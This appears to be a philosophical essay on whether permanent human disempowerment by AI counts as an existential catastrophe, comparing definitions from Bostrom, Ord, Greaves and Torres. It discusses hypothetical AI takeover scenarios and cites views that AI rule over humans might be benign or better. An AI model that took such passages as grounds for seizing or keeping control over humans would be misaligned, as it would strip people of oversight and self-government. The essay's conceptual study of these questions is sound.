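# Does Permanent Human Disempowerment Count as an Existential Catastrophe? Evaluative and Descriptive Definitions

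## What has to be decided, and the ideas it requires

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity's long-term future or permanently ruins it. Human extinction is the standard example, but philosophers and AI researchers also use the term for some events that leave people alive. Permanent human disempowerment, a condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, is a disputed case. Whether it counts depends partly on how one defines existential catastrophe and partly on what one thinks makes a future good.

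Suppose that AI systems come to run the world permanently. They competently manage the economy, the courts, scientific research and the settlement of other planets. Humans live to 150 in good health, with plenty of company and interesting things to do, but they cannot change the arrangement. No vote, strike, revolt or negotiation, by this generation or any later one, would alter how things are run.

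One reader calls this an existential catastrophe because humanity might have governed itself for millions of years, corrected its mistakes and decided what to do with the resources beyond Earth, and now it never will. Another reader finds the label absurd, since nobody has died and nearly everyone lives better than people do today. The two could agree on every fact about this world and still disagree, because the first compares it with the future humanity could have had and the second compares it with the present.

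Vladimir Nesov's *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, discusses a similar case, in which humanity keeps the Solar System but loses the rest of the reachable universe, some four billion galaxies. Nesov counts this as an existential catastrophe, while granting that many people would not call it "doom". One commenter replied that it would be absurd to class the loss of resources humanity does not yet have with the violent death of everyone. Another thought the case might be no catastrophe at all, because AI systems that leave humans a solar system would probably do broadly good things with the galaxies too. A third would use the term only if everybody dies. They disagree partly about what a word means and partly about how bad the outcome would be, and these disagreements are easy to confuse.

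### Why the category is wider than extinction

An existential risk is a risk that an existential catastrophe will happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in this sense in 2002, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, and his wording already covered outcomes short of extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that the concept is this broad because people who study the worst outcomes of new technologies worry at least as much about several outcomes other than extinction that would be similarly bad. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never regains advanced technology. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, with most future people living badly under it. If these outcomes would be nearly as bad as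 extinction, a concept that excluded them would be of limited use for deciding what to prevent.

A collapse of civilisation must be both global and irreversible to count as an existential catastrophe, according to the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* entry. A global collapse followed by recovery is a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

Most scholars accept the wider category. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found only one author who restricted existential risk to extinction, although they note that two earlier works describe the narrow definition as the most common. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), however, proposes that existential risk should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, because critics and believers alike shift between kinds of harm without saying which they mean. This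 gives a clear test that rules out the comfortable-humans example, but it also rules out permanent tyranny. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for an outcome in which everyone goes on existing. She replies that the wider concept would then need a different name, though we would still have to define it.

Other writers explicitly count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints that includes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment, and notes that disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. The comfortable humans seem to fit this last endpoint, because they have lost both their influence and any means of regaining it. But the paper also describes existential AI risk in terms of outcomes that destroy or drastically curtail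 humanity's future potential, and it is much less obvious that their situation fits that description. To settle this, we would need to know what "potential" means and how much of it has been lost.

Extinction is a form of permanent disempowerment, since dead people can't make decisions, and *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung, 2024) gives it as an example. So the hard cases are those in which humans survive. Nearly everyone who accepts the wider category would include permanent tyranny, but their reasons for including it matter. If tyranny counts because people can never escape the rule of others, then the comfortable humans are in the same position, but if it counts because people live miserably under it, we can infer little about them. In Greaves's version of the case, most people have very low welfare, so a reader can agree with her about tyranny without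 taking a side on the comfortable humans.

### Evaluative and descriptive definitions

Killing is causing a death, so two people who disagree about euthanasia, war and the death penalty can still agree in each case on whether a killing took place. Murder, in the everyday sense, is wrongful killing. An opponent of the death penalty who calls an execution murder is therefore judging it to be wrong, and a supporter who rejects the word can still agree with the opponent about everything that happened.

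Definitions of existential catastrophe differ in the same way. Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts, such as good, bad, value or desirable, and evaluative if it uses at least one. Some philosophers say "moralised" instead of "evaluative". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Keeling, Gabriel, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a non-moralised definition of an AI assistant, as an agent whose function is to perform administrative tasks for a user, with a moralised one, on which its function is to promote the user's well-being. The two words mean the same thing here, but "evaluative" fits existential catastrophe better because, unlike murder, an existential catastrophe doesn't require that anybody did wrong. It requires only a bad enough outcome, which an asteroid could cause.

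Two simple definitions show what hangs on the choice:

- An existential catastrophe is an event after which humanity can never again determine its own future.
- An existential catastrophe is an event about as bad for the long-term future as the early extinction of humanity, or worse.

Anyone who knows the facts can see that the takeover in the example meets the descriptive definition, whatever they think of life under the AI systems. To say whether it meets the evaluative definition, they must first judge how good that life is and how good the alternatives would have been. An evaluative definition need not include a theory of value. It can use words like "desirable" as placeholders, which readers fill in with their own views of what is worth wanting.

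The two kinds are not always easy to separate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes disempowerment as a loss of "meaningful influence", and people might disagree about which influence is meaningful because they disagree about what matters. The best-known definitions are not purely descriptive either. Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013) refers to the potential for "desirable" development, while the philosopher Toby Ord refers to humanity's potential without that adjective, which leaves more room for interpretation. In 2023, Greaves considered no existing definition purely descriptive except those that equate existential catastrophe with premature extinction.

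Ord and his fellow researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that a descriptive definition might have advantages, partly because some scientific settings discourage explicit talk of value. *Democratising Risk* gives a more critical reason for separating description from evaluation. It argues that abstract definitions can hide moral assumptions, which then affect the risks researchers prioritise and the policies they recommend. It proposes, among other things, separating the study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of extinction.

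Greaves sees no clear advantage in a descriptive definition over an evaluative one, because people with different values will disagree either way. With a descriptive definition, they can agree on which events are existential catastrophes but not on how bad those events are. With an evaluative one, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but argue over which events qualify. Her view seems right in general, but a descriptive definition can mislead people about disempowerment in particular. Most people who hear that something would be an existential catastrophe assume that it would be dreadful, yet under the descriptive definition above, a writer could truthfully apply the term to a world that many of those people would be glad to live in.

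### Expected value, impartiality and the total view

Judging how bad an event is for the long-term future means comparing futures that nobody can foresee. This is usually done with expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If the possible futures have values $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the expected value is $p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots$. In an invented example where immediate extinction is worth 0, there is an even chance, before AI systems take over, of an excellent future worth 100 and a mediocre one worth 20. The expected value is $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 20 = 60$. The takeover cuts the chance of the excellent future to 5%, and the expected value falls to $0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 20 = 24$. That is a loss of three-fifths, even though the excellent future is still possible. The result depends on the values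 assigned to the two futures, and people who agree on all the probabilities may assign very different values.

Judgments differ partly because people take different points of view. From an impartial point of view, a given amount of well-being counts the same whether a human, an animal or an AI system has it (if AI systems can have well-being at all). Someone with a special concern for humans gives extra weight to how humans fare, or to whether there are any. Greaves thinks that human extinction would plausibly be a disaster on either view, because humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being and are the only species on Earth with a realistic prospect of settling space. The two views differ over cases where something replaces us. Greaves says that if AI systems with the same morally relevant capacities replaced humanity, that need not be a catastrophe by impartial standards. One commenter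 under Nesov's post went further and guessed that AI systems would be better stewards of the universe than people. In the comfortable-humans example, an impartial judge has to consider how the AI systems fare and what other beings they create, which a judge who cares only about humans can ignore.

Population ethics, the part of ethics that deals with how many people should exist and how well off they should be, is another source. On the total view, the goodness of an outcome, as far as welfare is concerned, is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. A thousand good lives are worth ten times as much as a hundred equally good ones. This makes the size of the future enormously important. If ten billion happy humans live on Earth at any one time, and trillions could have lived equally well elsewhere, then nearly all the possible value has gone, and the happiness of the ten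 billion hardly dents the loss. (The calculation changes if the AI systems fill the other planets with good lives, and whether it does is a matter for impartiality again.)

Many people reject this. On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and the trillions who never come into existence are not there to be worse off. This view makes it easier to side with the reader who sees no catastrophe. It also makes the badness of extinction less certain, as Greaves acknowledges, so extinction becomes an unreliable standard for judging other outcomes. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* objects to definitions based on potential on similar grounds, because they would make the universal adoption of a non-totalising population ethic an existential catastrophe in itself. The objection carries some weight because its author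 strongly favours totalising views and still thinks the terminology is needlessly biased.

Someone could conclude that the comfortable humans have lost a great deal without accepting the total view. They might care nothing for the trillions of people who would never exist, but hold that self-government is valuable in itself, however pleasant life is without it. Greaves's account is compatible with this, since she allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could in principle count as an existential catastrophe.

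### The order of decisions

These disagreements enter at different points, and it helps to take them in order, because an early choice can make a later one unnecessary.

1. Read the definition. If it is purely descriptive and loss of control is sufficient, the comfortable-humans example qualifies on the facts, and arguments about value cannot change that. If it is evaluative, the remaining decisions all matter.
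2. Fix whose future counts. It may be the future of humans alone, or of any intelligent life that began on Earth, AI systems included.
3. Choose the measure. A fall in expected value is one way to measure the loss. The disappearance of the best possible future is another, and in the numerical example above that future never disappeared.
4. Specify the disempowerment. The comfortable humans have lost their say over civilisation but can still build good lives for themselves, and Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats these as separate kinds of power.
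5. Judge its value. Bales mostly leaves this open, and remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society is a different matter from the loss of democratic control. What replaces human control matters too.
6. Check the argument. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, has one premise on which AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity and a further premise on which this is an existential catastrophe. A writer who defends only the first of these has argued for disempowerment, and needs either the second premise or a definition that makes it unnecessary.

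## Reading the definitions from 2002 to 2020

Most writers on existential catastrophe take their definition from Bostrom or Ord. Bostrom gave his original wording in *Existential Risks* (2002), revised it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and kept the revision nearly unchanged in *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 115), his book about AI far more intelligent than people. Ord's definition comes from *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers.

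| Wording | Whose future | Extinction | What else qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2002 | "Earth-originating intelligent life" | An "adverse outcome" would "annihilate" it | The outcome would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" |
| Bostrom 2013 | The same | Its "premature extinction" | "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" |
| Bostrom 2014 | The same | Its extinction | Permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for "future desirable development" |
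| Ord 2020 | "Humanity" | No separate clause | "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" |

Bostrom's three sentences define an existential risk, which threatens one of these outcomes. Greaves removes the threat from the 2013 sentence to define the catastrophe itself. Ord's definition needs no clause for extinction, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. In a passage that *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* quotes, Ord also includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that we might give rise to.

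The word "desirable" is missing from the 2002 definition and present from 2013, which suggests that Bostrom began with a descriptive definition and later moralised it. This is a natural way to read the 2002 sentence on its own, but most of the 2002 paper counts against it. If the reading were right, someone who thinks the comfortable humans have suffered an existential catastrophe could simply cite the original definition. Humanity had the potential to run its own affairs, and an AI takeover has permanently and drastically curtailed that potential, however well the AI systems run things afterwards.

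### What "potential" could mean

Bostrom never makes explicit what he means by "potential" in his definitions, as *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out, and Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines it. The word has at least three readings that matter here:

- **Capacity:** what humanity is able to do or become, whether or not it would be any good.
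- **Aspiration:** how far people are able to live the lives they want.
- **Value:** how good the future could be.

The comfortable humans have lost a capacity, since they can no longer govern their civilisation. Whether they have lost much by the standard of aspiration depends on what they want. Somebody who dreams of founding a republic on Mars has lost far more than somebody who never cared about politics. It also depends on when we ask. If the AI systems raise later generations to want nothing beyond what they have, those generations will live as they aspire to, although the people alive at the takeover might have been horrified. To apply the value reading, we have to judge how good this world is compared with the alternatives.

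Capacity and aspiration are both matters of fact, so a definition built on either could be purely descriptive. But nearly every irreversible change removes some capacity, and not all of these losses seem drastic. If humanity permanently lost the ability to wage nuclear war, few people would call that a drastic curtailment of its potential. The obvious way to decide which losses are drastic is to weigh capacities by how much good we could have done with them. The alternative is to measure one particular capacity, as Bostrom does for some of his cases.

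### Life sentences and enslavement

The best evidence that the 2002 definition covers every permanent disempowerment is a passage a few lines before it. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal. A terminal outcome either annihilates its targets or leaves them "irreversibly crippled", with far less potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". His examples of terminal outcomes include a lifetime prison sentence at the personal scale and permanent enslavement at the local scale.

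Prisoners and slaves can be healthy and well fed. If we extend permanent enslavement from one people to everyone, we get something close to permanent human disempowerment, and Bostrom doesn't consider whether the masters are kind. He also classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it. This suggests that permanence distinguishes an existential disaster from a horrible period of history, which again fits the idea that being ruled permanently is enough.

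But the account of "terminal" uses the aspiration reading, which doesn't support the conclusion that disempowerment is catastrophic whatever follows. Slavery and life imprisonment frustrate nearly everything a person might want to do, including choosing where to live, whom to live with and how to spend the day. The comfortable humans can still arrange their own lives, but they cannot change who runs the world. That reduces their potential "radically", as Bostrom requires, only if having a say in who runs the world is a very large part of the life they aspire to, as it surely is for some people. So the passage supports a weaker claim, that permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe if people mind it enough.

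### Reasons to think that the outcome must be bad

The 2002 definition requires an "adverse" outcome, and "adverse" is an evaluative word. The word alone is only weak evidence that Bostrom meant the definition to be evaluative, because people who write about risk routinely call the event they are worried about the adverse outcome. He may have been following that custom without meaning to make badness a requirement.

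Bostrom's remark about voluntary extinction is harder to explain away. He considers the possibility that humanity might one day become "illuminated" and choose to die out, as supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hope. He thinks this unlikely, but adds that if it really were better not to exist, we should not count the scenario as an existential disaster. His definition of extinction disasters, he says, implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. The remark concerns only extinction, but it would be odd to require that extinction be bad to count as an existential disaster and not require the same of disempowerment.

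The definition refers to the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. If AI systems belong to that category, their rule over humans might leave that potential intact or even increase it. But Bostrom doesn't use this subject consistently in 2002. He also describes an existential risk as one that imperils "humankind as a whole", and his list of extinction disasters includes a badly programmed superintelligence that we ask to solve a mathematical problem and that turns the solar system into a calculating device. The machine kills the humans but survives them, so on a strict reading some Earth-originating intelligence remains. Either he didn't count the machine as intelligent life, or he was writing loosely. This weakens any argument, on either side, that rests on the exact phrase.

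Bostrom also uses the concept of existential disaster in a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. If permanent disempowerment always counted as an existential disaster, a world in which AI systems ruled for ever and produced an enormously good future for humans and everyone else would not be an okay outcome. A follower of maxipok would have to treat it as a failure, alongside extinction. Someone might accept that, but it would be surprising if Bostrom had built it into the rule without comment.

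### Where disempowerment falls in the 2002 classes

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, with names borrowed in part from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- **Bangs:** Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** Human life continues, but humankind can never develop into "posthumanity". By this Bostrom means a society of technologically enhanced beings, much cleverer and longer-lived than us, that we might one day become.
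- **Shrieks:** Humankind reaches posthumanity in some form, but one that covers only a sliver of what would have been "possible and desirable".
- **Whimpers:** A posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things we value, or ends up realising only a minuscule degree of what it could have achieved.

The 2002 paper already used the word "desirable", though in its definition of shrieks, a subcategory of existential risk, rather than in its main definition. Bostrom acknowledges that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable, although he thinks some would qualify on most reasonable interpretations.

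Bostrom's scenarios of takeover are all shrieks. In the one he describes most fully, researchers transfer a human mind from a brain to a computer. This "upload" repeatedly makes itself more intelligent, and soon it is far more powerful than everyone else and can stop anyone from doing the same. Everyone else is thoroughly disempowered, but his reason for calling this a shriek is that the world may then reflect the preferences of one egoist, and so may well realise only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. He gives "flawed superintelligence" a single sentence, about a badly programmed machine that takes over and pursues the faulty goals it was given.

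Bostrom also imagines a small group that controls the first superintelligence and uses it to take over the world. He says this would count as a shriek "depending on what those values are", meaning the values of the machine's owners or designers. This isn't quite the disempowerment of humanity, because a few humans are still in charge, but everyone else loses control completely and permanently. Even so, Bostrom's classification depends on what the rulers would do with their power. Presumably he would apply the same test if the ruler were a machine.

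Crunches seem to offer more support for the view that disempowerment is enough, but a scenario counts as a crunch because humankind never becomes posthuman, not because people lose power. Bostrom's example is a world government, perhaps religious or ecological, that uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt and permanently prevents humanity from reaching a posthuman level. He cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known scenario of this type, although most of the novel's citizens are healthy, entertained and content. A democracy that freely and irrevocably gave up new technology would also be a crunch. Bostrom remarks that, given how he has defined existential risks, a failure to develop technological civilisation would by itself mean that we had suffered an existential disaster.

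In a footnote to his discussion of crunches, Bostrom considers a case very close to rule by AI, in which a badly programmed superintelligence decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. He finds it questionable whether this could count as a "whimper". He probably meant "crunch", given where the note appears, though "whimper" is in both the text on his website and the one published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. For the scenario to count as a crunch, the superintelligence would have to be too limited to be a form of posthumanity itself. Otherwise it would be a shriek. The AI systems that rule the comfortable humans run scientific research and settle other planets, so they don't seem that limited. Their rule is therefore a shriek if it realises a very narrow band of what is desirable, but it fits none of the four classes if what they build is splendid.

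Disempowerment could also come gradually, in which case the relevant class is whimpers. In an appendix, Bostrom describes a future economy in which some agents, whom he calls hobbyists, spend part of their resources on things that are valuable but unproductive. More single-minded competitors outgrow them. If property rights hold up nearly perfectly, the hobbyists keep what they own, but their share of the total keeps shrinking. He says this may or may not qualify as a whimper, depending on whether the lost potential is great enough. Humans who kept the Solar System while AI systems took the rest of the universe, as in Nesov's case, would be in much the same position, so the original paper leaves that case open.

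In the same appendix, Bostrom also suggests that the only way to protect the hobbyists may be to have a singleton, a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation. His two examples are a democratic world government and a "friendly superintelligence". He doesn't specify whether the superintelligence would leave the final say with humans. But he would hardly list it so casually as a possible way to avoid an existential disaster if he thought that handing over control was always a disaster in itself.

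### What changed in 2013

The 2013 paper replaces the old classes with ones based on "technological maturity". A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum it could feasibly achieve. "Humanity" in the new classes means Earth-originating intelligent life.

| 2013 class | Criterion | Nearest 2002 class | AI rule over surviving humans falls here if |
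|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bangs | It later ends in extinction before maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunches | The AI systems permanently hold technology below that level |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Shrieks and some whimpers | The AI systems reach maturity but realise only a small part of the possible value |
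| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later developments ruin | Other whimpers | The takeover comes after a good start and permanently ruins the prospects |

Bostrom says that a machine civilisation able to invent and use the relevant technologies quickly would already count as mature. The world of the comfortable humans probably reaches maturity, which would rule out permanent stagnation and leave flawed realization as the most likely class. A realization is "dismally" flawed when it produces only a small part of the value that could otherwise have existed. A future under AI rule could therefore be dismally flawed even if people live better than they do today, but showing that humans have lost control is not enough to establish that it is. One of Bostrom's examples is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks "some other crucial ingredient".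 Someone who believes that self-government is such an ingredient can use this example, but must also argue that only a small part of the possible value remains without it.

A flawed realization doesn't require loss of control either. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everybody agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked like the best of all but was in fact dismal, and so ruin humanity's future while fully in control of it.

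The 2013 paper also changed the measure of how badly an existential catastrophe affects people from "terminal" intensity to "crushing" severity, which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. It dropped the phrase about the life people aspire to and the examples of enslavement and life imprisonment, which were the best evidence for treating disempowerment as sufficient in 2002. If "crushing" meant worse than life today, it would exclude the comfortable humans. But Bostrom says that all four classes involve crushing severity, and they include futures full of very happy minds, so he must be comparing people's lives with the ones they could have had.

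Bostrom's 2013 definition added the word "desirable", but its treatment of extinction is less evaluative than that of the 2002 definition. He now counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, while conceding that some theories of value would make some of these extinctions relatively benign. He writes that being bad all things considered is not part of the definition. In 2002 he had said that an extinction that was for the best would not count.

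Bostrom calls the criteria for extinction and permanent stagnation purely descriptive and those for flawed realization and subsequent ruination normative, so he considers existential risk "in part an evaluative notion". He compares it to the concept of democracy. We can tell that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy without making a value judgment, but we cannot classify some states without taking a stand on a question of value. Under the 2013 definition, a takeover after which the AI systems permanently freeze technology at today's level is an easy case, because readers can classify it without agreeing about how pleasant life would be. The case of the comfortable humans is difficult because classifying it requires a value judgment.

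In 2013, Bostrom allowed the term "existential risk" for outcomes that we reasonably judge *might* be existentially bad, even when we know exactly what will happen and it would not in fact be bad. People who can't decide how bad the comfortable humans' situation is may therefore still call it an existential risk. This makes it fairly easy to justify treating permanent disempowerment as an existential risk, but showing that it would be an existential catastrophe if it happened takes a further argument.

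### Ord and the dystopias that people want

Ord's explanations suggest that his definition is evaluative, even though, like the original one, it doesn't contain the word "desirable". So that word doesn't seem to be what makes a definition evaluative.

Ord counts an event as an existential catastrophe only if it destroys almost all of our potential, though he sets no exact threshold. If our potential greatly exceeds what we have now, something that merely locked in the present state of civilisation would qualify. Ord admits that it may seem strange to call this a catastrophe, and compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the choice may have settled how the rest of its life will go. The comparison supports the view that disempowered but comfortable humans have suffered a catastrophe, because it shows that a pleasant life can involve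 an enormous loss. But it supports that view only to the extent that the loss is enormous, and it would be weaker if the uneducated child's guardians provided a magnificent life by other means.

Ord's category of unrecoverable dystopia covers worlds in which civilisation survives in a terrible form and cannot escape it. He divides these worlds by who wants them. In an undesired dystopia nobody does, but people cannot coordinate to change it. In an enforced dystopia a small group wants it and imposes it on the rest. In a desired dystopia the people want it. Permanent rule by AI systems most closely resembles an enforced dystopia, with the systems in place of the small group, but it would look more like a desired one if people came to like it.

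Desired dystopias show most clearly what Ord means by potential, because we cannot identify them by looking for coercion. His examples include worlds that never recognise some important form of harm or injustice, worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds in which we deliberately replace ourselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. To recognise the first kind, we have to know what counts as an injustice, and to recognise the last, we have to know what makes one successor less valuable than another. Ord's definition drops the word "desirable", but applying it to these cases still requires judgments about what is desirable.

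### Is any of the definitions descriptive?

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an early criticism of the terminology, Torres (2015) argued that two definitions were in use. The first is Bostrom's 2002 wording, with a later gloss that explains "terminal" as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Torres called this definition "thoroughly normative". The second defines an existential risk as one that threatens the survival of the human species, and its criteria are objective. Torres considered the second more common in practice and found it on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

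Part of the case against Bostrom's wording is that "intelligent life" has no clear boundary. If a volcanic winter killed all humans but spared the chimpanzees, it is unclear whether intelligent life would have survived. This is a fair complaint about vagueness, but vague words, such as "tall", need not be evaluative. The argument about "potential" is better. A transhumanist, who hopes that technology will carry us beyond our present biology, thinks we reach our potential by becoming posthuman. An anarcho-primitivist might think we reach it by going back to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness instead of economic output. Torres holds that no facts could settle this disagreement. Calling the definition "thoroughly" evaluative still seems too strong, since most people can agree that an asteroid that kills everything has annihilated intelligent life. But "potential"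 is evaluative, and it is the part of the definition that matters for disempowerment.

Torres then shows that both definitions give strange results. If *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into a wiser, kinder and healthier species, our own species would have ceased to exist, and the definition about the species would make this an existential catastrophe. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction. The Problem of Bad Extinction arises for Bostrom's wording. Somebody uploads the mind of a religious extremist, which copies itself and becomes superintelligent. The copies destroy humanity, then colonise the cosmos and live happily ever after. According to Torres, no existential catastrophe has happened by Bostrom's definition, since Earth-originating intelligent life is flourishing as never before. (A footnote adds that this assumes a transhumanist idea of potential.)

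This is nearly the same takeover as the one in Bostrom's own paper, where a single upload seizes power, which Bostrom classed as an existential risk. But the world that follows is poor in Bostrom's story and thriving in Torres's. So Torres, who was attacking the 2002 definition, assumed that permanent human disempowerment is not enough to meet it, even when the humans are dead. Torres tentatively suggests specifying that the destruction must be of the current population or of any future population that we care about. This gets both cases right by making our values an explicit part of the definition.

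The definition about the species avoids such judgments, but like any definition in terms of extinction, it excludes the comfortable humans. It therefore doesn't help anyone who wants to count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe on purely descriptive grounds.

Greaves's finding that only definitions in terms of extinction are purely descriptive therefore casts doubt on the simple history. She works from Bostrom's 2013 wording and doesn't examine the one from 2002, but her reasoning applies to the earlier text too. Whether a definition in terms of potential is descriptive depends on how one spells out "potential", and she argues that the more plausible ways of doing so are at least partly evaluative (she prefers expected value). In 2002 Bostrom spelled it out partly through shrieks and whimpers, which he defined by what is desirable and what we value. His account was therefore partly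 evaluative from the start, and in 2013 he moved the evaluative element into the main definition.

*Democratising Risk* goes further and calls Bostrom's initial definitions "techno-utopian". His category of crunches gives this charge some support. Its criterion, that humankind never becomes posthuman, is factual, but Bostrom chose it because he thought a posthuman future could be extremely good. Torres's anarcho-primitivist would see nothing disastrous in missing that future. Greaves describes the general technique as replacing evaluative language with a description that one believes will pick out the important cases. People with other beliefs will notice a gap between the description and the evaluative language it replaced.

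Someone could argue that a future in which humanity permanently loses control would almost certainly be terrible, and on that basis define existential catastrophe to include all permanent disempowerment, just as Bostrom includes every permanent failure to reach technological maturity. This definition would be coherent, but Bostrom did not give it in 2002 or in 2013, and anyone who adopts it has to defend the belief behind it.

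## Deciding whose future counts

Suppose that the AI systems that rule the comfortable humans are conscious, and that their lives are better than any human life has ever been. They have friendships and quarrels, they make art, and they spread through the galaxy in enormous numbers. The humans live as pleasantly as before and still have no say in running the world. Whether this is an existential catastrophe may depend entirely on whose future the definition refers to. There are three main candidates:

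- ***Homo sapiens*:** the biological species and nobody else.
- **Humanity and its descendants:** the species together with whatever it turns into or creates, so long as the newcomers count as its successors.
- **Earth-originating intelligent life:** any intelligent beings that began on Earth, including any that owe nothing to us, such as a clever species that evolved from raccoons long after we had gone.

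How much value a takeover destroys can depend heavily on whose lives count. In an invented example, if humans had stayed in charge, the future would have held 60 units of value in human lives and 40 in the lives of AI systems that people built and welcomed as their successors. After the takeover, it holds 3 units in human lives and 90 in the lives of the ruling AI systems.

| Whose future counts | Without the takeover | After the takeover | Share lost |
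|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 60 | 3 | 95% |
| Humanity and its descendants, if the rulers are descendants | 100 | 93 | 7% |
| Humanity and its descendants, if the rulers are not | 100 | 3 | 97% |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | 100 | 93 | 7% |

Under the second candidate, the same world has lost either nearly everything or hardly anything, depending on whether its rulers count as our successors. People can agree on every fact about that world and still disagree about how much it has lost, so anyone who uses the second candidate has to decide what a successor is.

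Even "human extinction" is ambiguous in this way. In an article for Salon (2023), Torres describes a future in which technologically enhanced posthumans appear and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* then die out. Torres calls this "terminal" extinction, because our species is gone, but not "final" extinction, because it has left a successor. (Bostrom used "terminal" differently in 2002.) Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, adds that the different meanings can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best. Two people who agree that we must prevent human extinction may disagree about whether to build the posthumans or stop them. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers who write about extinction also use the word "humanity" in many ways, without any evident agreement.

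### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

Greaves shows why the first candidate is hard to defend. She starts with the simplest definition, which equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species, and corrects its faults.

One fault concerns timing. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and an extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for our decisions. So an extinction must be premature to count as an existential catastrophe.

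The word "species" causes more trouble. Greaves, like Torres, thinks it is no cause for concern if we merely evolve into a new species. She extends the point to a species that replaces us, whether we made it (genetically enhanced posthumans or AI) or it arose from mutations in a competitor species. By impartial standards, this need not be a catastrophe either, so long as the new species has the intelligence and sentience that made humans special.

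This suggests replacing "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth". But an uninhabitable Earth would not matter much if people, or beings relevantly like them, lived equally well on other planets. Dropping the reference to Earth altogether would go too far, because our extinction would then not count if an alien civilisation were thriving in a distant galaxy. Greaves is interested in how much value an event destroys, not in what proportion of the universe's value it destroys, and the aliens' happiness would not reduce the loss here. She therefore arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

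She doesn't accept this as a full definition of existential catastrophe, since it leaves out every catastrophe that people survive. But her reasoning about takeovers also applies to the case of the comfortable humans. If sentient AI systems could replace us completely without an existential catastrophe, it is hard to see, from an impartial view, how the same systems could cause one by taking over and leaving humans alive and happy. Anyone who thinks such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe must either care about something other than welfare or give humans special weight.

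Greaves's definition still doesn't quite capture what she cares about. In a footnote, she considers AI systems that take over and outlast humanity but cannot feel anything. She says this need not be an existential catastrophe either, if the systems go on to create large numbers of beings with high welfare. Suppose these beings were blissful but could never do science or hold a conversation. Intelligent, sentient life would have died out early, so the extinction-based definition would apply, yet the footnote implies that the outcome could be fine. She also states the more basic aim there, which is that large numbers of beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future.

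Origin on Earth is also a rough substitute for dependence on what happens on Earth. It works in ordinary cases because beings who started here usually depend on what happens here. But if aliens conquered Earth and used its resources to support trillions of good lives that would not otherwise have existed, an impartial judge would have to count those lives, wherever the aliens came from.

### What Bostrom and Ord mean by "humanity"

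Bostrom explicitly says in 2013 that by "humanity" he doesn't mean the biological species. He sees no reason to think that a species' boundaries match what we have reason to value. Turning into something else might be very desirable, and permanently ruling out such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

A narrower definition seems easier to apply, but it can still leave borderline cases. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) focuses on extinction partly because people might agree more easily on which scenarios count as extinction than on what benefits humanity. But the report leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but human emulations, which are working copies of human minds in software, continued to operate. Under the species criterion, humanity would be extinct, though the emulations' friends and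 relatives would probably disagree.

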